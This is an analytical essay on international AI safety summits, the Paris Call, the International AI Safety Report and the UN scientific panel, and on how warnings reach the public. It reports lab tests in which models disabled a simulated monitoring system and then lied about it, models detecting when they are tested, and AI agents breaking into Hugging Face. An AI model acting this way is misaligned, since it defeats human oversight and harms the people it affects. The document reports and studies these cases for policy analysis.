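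The United States and China, the two most important governments, were not persuaded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new structures of global governance. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against countries "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against powers that seek "digital hegemony". He wanted every country to be free to choose its own technology, and he promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Kratsios objected to international control and Fu to American dominance. Neither objection was that the danger is small, so further evidence about the risk might not change either man's position.

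### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, in person or by video, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The company heads included Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the guest list included no official representative of the European Union, even though the EU writes common rules for its members. EU leaders held their own AI meeting in Dublin four days later.

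The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) begins with the benefits of AI and aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". It then lists the efforts it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process (earlier guidelines for AI developers), the Seoul commitments, the Evian talks, the Security Council meeting and the Finnish–Norwegian call. Only the Seoul commitments come from the summit series. The list does not include Bletchley, New Delhi, Macron's own 2025 summit or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July. The signatories may not have meant the list to be complete, but most of its items date from the five months before the call.

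They made three main commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, drawing on an existing international network for evaluating advanced AI. ABC Color reported that the evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The Paris signatories added nuclear and radiological weapons to the chemical and biological ones that ministers in Seoul had named.

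Evaluators will publish results in a standard format in a public repository, so that officials in any country can compare models. Companies now choose their own tests and wording, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* observed that a standard format would be clearer than their often cryptic warnings. However, the signatories promised to publish only results that are not sensitive. A finding that a model can help somebody make a pathogen is extremely sensitive, so the public may never see the evaluations that matter most for catastrophic risk.

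Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to tell the public about the known abilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways of interrupting a model's operation. The last promise directly addresses one of the conditions British government scientists had listed for an existential threat, an AI's ability to avoid being switched off. Interruption works best for models that a company runs on its own computers. Mistral, one of the signatories, also publishes models for anyone to download, and a company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. Governments promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

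Third, the signatories promised to share information. They want stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and will study whether this needs a separate international mechanism. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals.

The declaration's first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia), according to *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026). Global News also named Japan, but it is not on Haber's list, which comes from the Canadian prime minister's office. Seventeen countries had signed by 20 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta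 had not signed by the day after the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Bessent had taken part.

Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since several governments at the meeting did not sign that day, including Britain, which had started the summit series. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

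CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc reported that the Call contains no shared risk limits. The signatories will measure dangerous abilities in the same way but have not agreed on what result should stop a release. If an evaluation showed that a model could help an untrained person make a nerve agent, one company might withhold it while another released it with a filter, and neither would have broken its commitment. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had already called for an international agency to set common "red lines" and verify that companies respect them, arguing that companies would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

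Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

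The Paris Call's first commitment would give governments a common way of measuring, which they need before they can sensibly set a common limit. But ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds by February 2025, and nearly two years after that date the signatories in Paris were still agreeing on how to test.

### The same host, 21 months later

The Paris Call is the best evidence that leaders changed their minds, because Macron had also hosted the summit where catastrophic risk nearly disappeared from discussion.

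| | AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 1,000 | About 50 |
| CBRN weapons | Not mentioned | A priority for evaluations |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A priority for evaluations and incident alerts |
| Companies' safety promises | Leaders "note" earlier ones | Ten companies sign new ones |
| Shared risk thresholds | None | None |
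| Countries signing | About 60 | 6 at first, 17 by 20 November |
| United States | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |

All of the first six countries except Bahrain had also signed the 2025 statement, according to the list published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025). Those five governments signed a weak text in 2025 and a much more specific one in 2026, so they had not been waiting for stronger wording before they would sign.

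After the 2025 summit, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that governments should have required companies to test new systems and share the results. She also wanted a deadline for binding international law and clearer capability thresholds. Macron's second meeting produced promises of testing and published results, but no requirement, deadline or threshold. Olson had also written that governments should not need a calamity to wake them up. The July incident was much less than a calamity, but it seems to have woken some of them up.

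Macron kept his commercial aims. The signatories called for a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework, which is what companies usually ask for, and Mistral signed alongside its American competitors. In 2025 Macron had already argued that people would need rules before they trusted AI. He now seems to think catastrophic risk could destroy that trust, whereas his organisers had treated it as a distraction.

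He had also begun to treat AI as a matter of national security at home. In October he devoted a meeting of his defence council to it, and his office ranked AI alongside nuclear technology and space, Clubic reported. But two years after the EU's deadline, French companies' cybersecurity duties still depended on a bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session. The Assembly's leaders took the bill off the agenda again in October, the day before the scheduled debate.

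### Bridgetown

Most of the countries at these meetings were rich, and the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, was partly a response to that. Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, co-hosted it on 23 November. They expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and members of the UN's new scientific panel. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and devoted one round table to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

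Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, explained beforehand why poorer countries should care about safety. A company may develop a model in one of two or three places, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere". Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report*, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. If an AI system attacked a hospital network or a port, most of the poorest countries would have no such team to call. His figures suggest that poorer countries may need help with safety more urgently than anyone, although organisers of earlier summits had usually presented safety as the concern of rich countries and access as the concern of poor ones.

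The organisers ended the day by issuing the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They proposed shared regional pools of AI processors so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

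Guterres made the most specific request, asking governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. They would need a shared understanding of the dangers, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. His envoy had stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, and no single model would suit them all.

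The hosts had not planned a negotiated outcome, so they avoided the process that had removed warnings from earlier declarations. But this also means that no government is bound, even politically, by what Mottley and Guterres said. Guterres's deadline is a request, and governments can let it pass quietly, as they did with the Seoul ministers' deadline.

### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump responded for the United States on 22 September, the day after the launch of the Finnish–Norwegian call. In his speech to the General Assembly, he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Karadeglija. A week later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported. Kratsios gave the reasoning when he told the Security Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. In this view, a pause would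 also harm people, because it would delay whatever cures and growth AI can bring.

The argument is serious if the danger is small or if waiting would not reduce it. It is much weaker if a delay of some months would let researchers fix a fault that could lead to a catastrophe, because most of the benefits would still arrive afterwards. Kratsios did not say which situation he thought applied.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back without instructions from a summit. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

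The American government supported some precautions. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, like the Paris Call. Google and Meta thus made safety promises to their own president, but six weeks later they had not joined the promises to foreign governments. Washington also seems to object more to international supervision than to safety measures.

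Four days before the accord, after a meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel between the two countries for handling AI incidents. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue, which the Americans named after "super intelligence" and the Chinese after AI, according to Reuters. The Paris signatories also wanted alerts about serious incidents, but neither the United States nor China had signed. For a fast-moving accident, a working channel between Washington and Beijing might be more useful than a repository backed by 17 countries, though other governments would have to hope that one of the two told them.

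### Counting speeches

According to the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. If each spoke for a different country, that is about 70% of the UN's 193 members. Leaders get only a few minutes at the podium and also have wars, debts and elections to talk about, so the increase shows that AI has become an ordinary subject of world politics.

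This does not show that 135 leaders are worried about catastrophe, because a concern about AI can be about jobs, faked videos or lack of access to the technology. Many speakers that week were concerned about weapons. Guterres warned of "killer robots", and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. These are grave matters, but a drone that selects its own target is a different problem from a model that escapes its developer's control.

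The count is also little help in judging whether summits or events influenced the leaders. It compares 2017 with 2026, and ChatGPT, the first four summits and the break-in at Hugging Face all came in between. The 2026 total cannot show how much of the increase followed each. Counts for 2024 and 2025 would be more useful. If the number was already above 100 by then, the July incident would have changed what leaders said about AI more than how many mentioned it.

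## How does the scientific evidence reach the people at the table?

Few of the leaders who spoke about AI at the United Nations in September 2026 had probably read the research themselves, but their officials could brief them from two expert reviews. The older is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The newer comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both describe ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and both came out shortly before governments met. Yet the declarations from Paris and New Delhi contain almost nothing of what the scientists wrote.

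### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The government does not control the text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 writers drafted the latest edition, and outside specialists read the early versions. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society, and decided for themselves which comments to accept.

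Governments contribute to the report through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, as well as most of the rich democracies. These nominees gave "technical feedback only", so a government could tell the writers that a claim was wrong but could not remove it for being inconvenient. In exchange, no government has to endorse the report. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any government that supported it.

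The scientists also disagree among themselves. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such fears. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent reviewers. These companies hold much of the evidence, and the writers would have made more mistakes without them, though a reader might suspect the companies of softening the text.

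The writers make no specific policy recommendations. Neither did those of the first full edition, which drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Leaving recommendations out probably helps keep so many governments involved, because an adviser from Beijing and one from Brussels can agree on how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory experiment without agreeing on whether its developer should need a licence.

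But it also means that ministers can finish the report without knowing what anyone wants them to do. The report lists "challenges for policymakers" after each risk, but these mostly describe difficulties. On AI tools for biology, for example, it says governments must choose between restricting open tools and supporting them for medical research, but it doesn't recommend either. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, Bengio said that AI was advancing faster than the methods for managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

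### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, is 220 pages long. Bengio and colleagues organised it around what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is conclusive may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait until it is, people may already have been harmed.

Biological weapons are a clear example of the dilemma. One OpenAI model reportedly outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Researchers have also used AI to design a modified virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria. However, anyone making a weapon still has to find equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts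 think these barriers will stop most novices.

The best way to settle the question would be an "uplift study", in which researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, and compare how far each gets. Researchers can't legally have volunteers make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need similar skills. Earlier uplift studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and the models soon became outdated. A more recent one, by Anthropic, found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. A government relying on this result depends on a company's study of its own product, though the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

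The evidence on hacking is firmer because criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their attacks. In one major competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in. Performance was uneven, however. One system came in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but failed every problem in a professional one. It was also unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

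Bengio and colleagues explain that a severe loss of control would require an AI system that is capable of undermining human control, tends to use that capability, and operates somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They judge that existing systems lack the necessary capabilities. However, in laboratory tests, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly detect when researchers are testing them, so a test may fail to reveal a dangerous capability.

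The third condition should interest officials most, because governments can act on it without solving any scientific problem. The danger depends partly on whether people connect an AI system to a power grid or a financial network, what the system can reach from there, and which actions it may take without permission. A ministry that buys AI software makes some of these choices itself.

### How the writers handle disagreement

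Experts disagree about loss of control. Some think such scenarios implausible, while others take seriously even "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this dispute and trace it to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. This explanation is more useful to a minister than a statement that experts disagree, because it shows which facts would settle the dispute.

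The report is less helpful about how many experts hold each view, since "some experts" could mean a handful or a majority. For the pace of progress to 2030, it includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Its key findings on loss of control contain no comparable numbers. The institute's estimates of catastrophe, which differ widely between groups, would have shown readers how large the disagreement is.

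Cautious wording also lets people draw different messages from the same sentence. An official who wants to put the subject aside can quote the judgement that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, while one who wants to act can quote the rest of the sentence, a warning that the relevant abilities are improving. The phrase used about biological weapons, "could not rule out", is close to wording that sceptical governments could accept at Bletchley. After three years in which companies started adding safeguards on that basis, a reader may reasonably ask for a more definite judgement.

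The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, used evidence published before December 2025, so its findings were already at least two months old. It stated that no one had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a minister still relying on the report would have had a poor idea of what AI agents could do.

### Published in time for the summit, but not for its text

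| Edition | Published | Summit that followed | State of the summit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders and ministers endorsed their texts within days |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | EU governments had approved the final text by 6 February |
| Two key updates | October and November 2025 | None immediately | Work on the New Delhi programme was under way |
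| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | The draft of 10 February had the final sentence on security |

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out eight days before EU governments finished approving the Paris statement, based on the publication date in the report's encyclopedia entry. The second edition came out a week before the New Delhi draft. By then diplomats had usually been arguing over the wording for weeks, and reopening a text for a new report would have risked losing signatures. Publishing just before a summit helps attract journalists, but it is too late to have much influence on the declaration.

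Timing is only part of the explanation, because officials had other chances to learn the findings. The nominated advisers had commented on drafts before publication. The first key update had appeared four months before the New Delhi summit, and its writers explained in Transformer that AI was moving too fast for one report a year.

Over the same period, the report concentrated more on the risks that governments had asked about in 2023, while the governments turned to other questions. The first full edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as extreme risks. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their focus to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN's new panel would deal with broader risks, and they quoted the Bletchley Declaration to explain the choice. Meanwhile, India's organisers were preparing a summit on seven themes,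 with safety making up half of one.

The ministers who supported the report still knew what was in it, or at least their staff did. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, signed one of its forewords. He praised model testing, "dangerous capability thresholds" and promises to add safeguards once a model reaches those thresholds. He also described the world's methods for managing risk as "still immature". Eighteen days later he announced a declaration that does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". He was speaking for India alone in the foreword, whereas the declaration needed the agreement of dozens of governments.

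Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote the other ministerial foreword, which never uses the word "risk". He hoped that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. Someone who read only his foreword could mistake a 220-page review of dangers for an account of economic opportunities.

Organisers gave the report little prominence at either summit. In Paris, participants discussed it in a back room. Narayan had promised that it would be "showcased" in New Delhi, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that its findings would inform the discussions there. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi, but governments left it out of their declaration. He had not expected a treaty from the summit. He told Transformer that countries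 can coordinate informally and that summits help them do so. If he is right, the report may have influenced conversations that left no public record.

### The missing American nominee

The United States backed the first full edition, but it is not among the countries that nominated an adviser for the second. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether they objected to something in the text.

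They may not have needed to, because the administration's July 2025 AI plan had already opposed international bodies that write rules for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A State Department official still saw some value in working with other countries on harms that were actually occurring. A report that set no rules and documented real cyberattacks would seem to qualify for that kind of cooperation, so the refusal looks more like a general dislike of international projects than a judgement on the science.

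American researchers and companies still took part, and the report would probably have contained much the same evidence with official US support. The lack of that support matters more in negotiations, because summit declarations need consensus and a delegation can more easily reject a sentence about loss of control if its government has never accepted the science behind it. The United States also has most of the leading AI companies and about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

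### What changes a policymaker's mind

Ministers' public statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Vaishnaw may have meant what his foreword said and taken a practical approach to the declaration, or he may have signed a foreword that his officials wrote. When Narayan called extreme risks "super long-term" weeks after helping to launch the report, either the evidence had not persuaded him or he had a political reason to speak as if it had not.

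Research on other subjects suggests that a good briefing can change what politicians do. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and three other economists report experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt the letters. In another, officials were willing to pay for the results of studies, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their estimates when they learned the results.

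A briefing on catastrophic AI risk is unlikely to achieve as much. A reminder letter costs little and brings in money within the year, and a mayor loses almost nothing if it fails. Precautions against AI may anger companies and investors immediately, and if they succeed, the public does not see the harm they prevented. The preference for large studies is also discouraging, because the evidence on biological weapons comes from small studies and the evidence on loss of control comes largely from laboratory scenarios.

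The Brazilian results support the report's decision to involve nominees from each government. A minister is probably more likely to accept a finding if someone in their own government has checked it and can explain it in an hour. Many governments have no one who can do this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new group of experts, concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical skill to assess the most capable models.

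### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established this panel in August 2025 and asked it to report every year, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Its 40 members serve for three years. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented it to leaders as a source of "more facts and evidence". SpaceDaily carried a news report that compared its purpose to that of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

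The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appointed the experts Guterres had recommended. According to the United Nations, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, as do two Chinese scientists. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least two other members also advised on Bengio's Safety Report, which the UN panel cites when it describes the "evidence dilemma", so the two reviews are not fully independent.

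The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first dialogue on AI governance. Its members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and they found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks later.

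Guterres's change of tone between February and September is harder to explain because both the break-in and a warning from scientists he had chosen himself came between his two speeches. He may have needed both, since the scientists had described the danger in general terms and the break-in gave him an example.

The panel's members were blunter about catastrophe than any summit declaration since Bletchley, but they also covered more subjects. They discussed the benefits of AI first, then deepfakes, mental health, misinformation and cybercrime, and then the worst outcomes. They were more hesitant than Bengio and colleagues about biological and chemical weapons. They agreed that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but said they could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger.

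The UN's experts have a mandate that excludes military uses of AI, so they did not consider autonomous weapons or governments' own chemical and biological programmes. A head of state who asked them for all the ways AI could kill large numbers of people would get an incomplete answer.

Bengio was more direct when he spoke for himself. At the launch, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (UN News, 2026). Reuters made this the main point of its story, which Business Standard published as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). An official who read only that day's news would have learned more about catastrophic risk than one who read the panel's summary from the beginning, but less about the other topics it covered.

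The UN panel's members were supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but they did not quite do so. They described the AI summits as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested that a permanent platform at the UN was "one promising option". They may well be right about the summits, whose agenda changes with the host. But a UN panel that sees merit in a larger role for the UN will not persuade a government that already distrusts it.

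### Approval line by line

The IPCC gives governments much more say over the text. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence in a meeting that can last many days. The scientists attend and can reject wording that does not match the underlying chapters.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
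| Who chooses the scientists | The chair and his team choose the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate, and the IPCC's elected scientists select |
| Governments' part in the text | Technical comments through their nominees | No approval of the content | Line-by-line approval of the summary |
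| Policy recommendations | None | None formally, though members favour some options | None |
| Usual interval | About a year, with updates | A year, with shorter briefs | Five to seven years for a full assessment |

Approving a scientific report gives governments a stake in its findings. In 2021 the IPCC's member governments approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet, and after that their negotiators could hardly claim that the cause was unknown. No government has made a similar commitment to the findings on AI. In February, Vaishnaw praised the Safety Report and announced a declaration that didn't include it, and nobody could accuse India of breaking a commitment. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on AI assessments, which used climate change as a model, argued that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards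 acting together. For AI, that step is only partly complete, because scientists share such a picture but governments have not endorsed it.

The disadvantage is that diplomats can remove findings that embarrass them. In 2014, delegates cut material from an IPCC summary that sorted countries' greenhouse gas emissions by income group, because it might have affected who would have to pay for reductions. The analysis survived in the full report, which far fewer people read. In an equivalent AI summary, the United States might object to a sentence about the risks of racing ahead, China to one about attacks by groups linked to governments, and France to one about models that anyone can download, which cannot be recalled once released. Negotiators took only about two weeks to make the Bletchley draft's warning about control vaguer.

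Delay is a greater problem for AI than for the climate, because the evidence goes out of date sooner. Most of the IPCC's findings on warming are still true when delegates finish approving them. Part of the Safety Report was out of date within six months, even though it didn't need anyone's approval before publication.

IPCC delegates can shorten or delete a finding, but the authors in the room can refuse any change that would make it false. No scientist had that power over the texts from the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi.

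## Does the public hear the warning?

At the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Probably few of them got the idea from a summit. The New Delhi meeting ended seven months earlier with a declaration that never mentions risk. Most people learn about summits from journalists, who have often written about subjects other than catastrophe.

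### What journalists took from each summit

Of the summits, Bletchley came closest to giving the press a single story about danger. On 2 November, the summit's second day, Rishi Sunak held a public conversation with Elon Musk. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* treated the conversation as officially separate from the summit but representative of it, because both brought long-term risks to the forefront. A prime minister's conversation with a famous billionaire will reach people who would never read a declaration, but some of them will remember the billionaire more than the risks discussed.

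Observers of the Paris summit disagree about what dominated the news. CSIS thought it was the American and British refusal to sign. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, thought most coverage was about the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), published during the summit, is an example of that coverage. A year later the AI Now Institute recalled mainly President Macron "chest-thumping" about France's AI companies. These are the impressions of people with strong views about what the summit should have been, and none of them counted articles. But none of them, including MacCarthy, who was pleased to see catastrophic risk pushed aside, remembered it as the main story.

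The crowds at the New Delhi summit gave journalists something to write about other than risk. According to ThePrint's round-up of foreign coverage, *The Economist* wrote that an earnest discussion of risks had "morphed into something like a giant trade show" and that delegates were complaining about three-hour queues. The organisers held 793 public events, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, so reporters who wanted to cover loss of control had to seek the topic out.

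The word "safety" in a headline may not refer to catastrophic risk. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) is about job security and the safety of children.

Campaigners have also tried to use the summits to get the danger into the news. PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful models, organised small protests in several countries in the week before the Seoul summit. Protests give editors a photograph and a blunt slogan, which a declaration does not, but editors can easily leave small protests out of their coverage.

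### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Researchers have measured how much AI news deals with extreme risk, though over a span of years rather than for a particular summit. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They used GPT-4o to identify articles that described harm from AI and to categorize the harms. Of 16,312 such articles, 7.24% mentioned existential risk. About half mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. The share mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

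The 7.24% is probably too low as a measure of catastrophic risk. Allaham and colleagues counted extinction and loss of control as existential, but they put help with chemical or biological weapons under "content safety", alongside child abuse material and abusive language. The figure is also rough. In a sample they checked by hand, GPT-4o had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category, and they couldn't read most of the articles they had selected because of paywalls and missing pages. They also pooled the whole period, so their figures don't show whether the share rose in November 2023.

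News coverage of AI changed a year before the first summit. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that words of danger and warning had become more common. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. Readers of such articles learn that someone is worried, but not that the worry might be about a bioweapon or a model that evades its operators. Warnings had also been uncommon before then. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and focused on economics.

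Coverage also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that outlets in six countries, including Britain and India, ranked the risks of AI differently. The same declaration might therefore get much more coverage in Britain than in India.

People do not seem to have searched for more information after the summits. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is only modest evidence that the warning failed to reach people, since someone who hears it on the evening news has no particular reason to search for either phrase.

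### Before and after

The American arm of the polling company YouGov has asked people before and after two summits how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025.

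| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Seven months before Bletchley |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 18 days after Bletchley |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | Ten weeks before Paris |
| March 2025 | 37% | The month after Paris |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | Over four months after Paris |

Concern did not rise after Bletchley, where governments had warned of catastrophe, or fall after Paris, where the organisers had played it down. Both results are consistent with most Americans not noticing either meeting, but the later polls have a margin of error of about four points, so a small effect might not show up in them. The only clear rise came between March and June 2025, when there was no summit.

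If the figure had jumped in November 2023, the change could not have been attributed to the Bletchley summit alone. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman three days before the poll, and the dismissal and its aftermath made news worldwide. Between the polls before and after the Paris summit, DeepSeek released its R1 model and Donald Trump returned to the White House. AI companies release products or have accidents in most months, so there is nearly always another possible explanation for a change around a summit.

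A longer series points the same way. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Pew carried out its 2023 survey in the summer, before the Bletchley summit, so the share has hardly changed over four summits. But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and someone can be uneasy about chatbots at work without fearing extinction. Gallup (2026) found more movement in the share who think AI does more harm than good, which was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The cheerful mood at the Paris summit could have contributed to the drop, but a yearly poll gives no reason to favor that explanation over many others.

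Polls from September 2026 show how people respond when a warning reaches them. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in over the summer, and researchers and company heads were talking publicly about extinction and a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A summit declaration seems unlikely to reach as many people.

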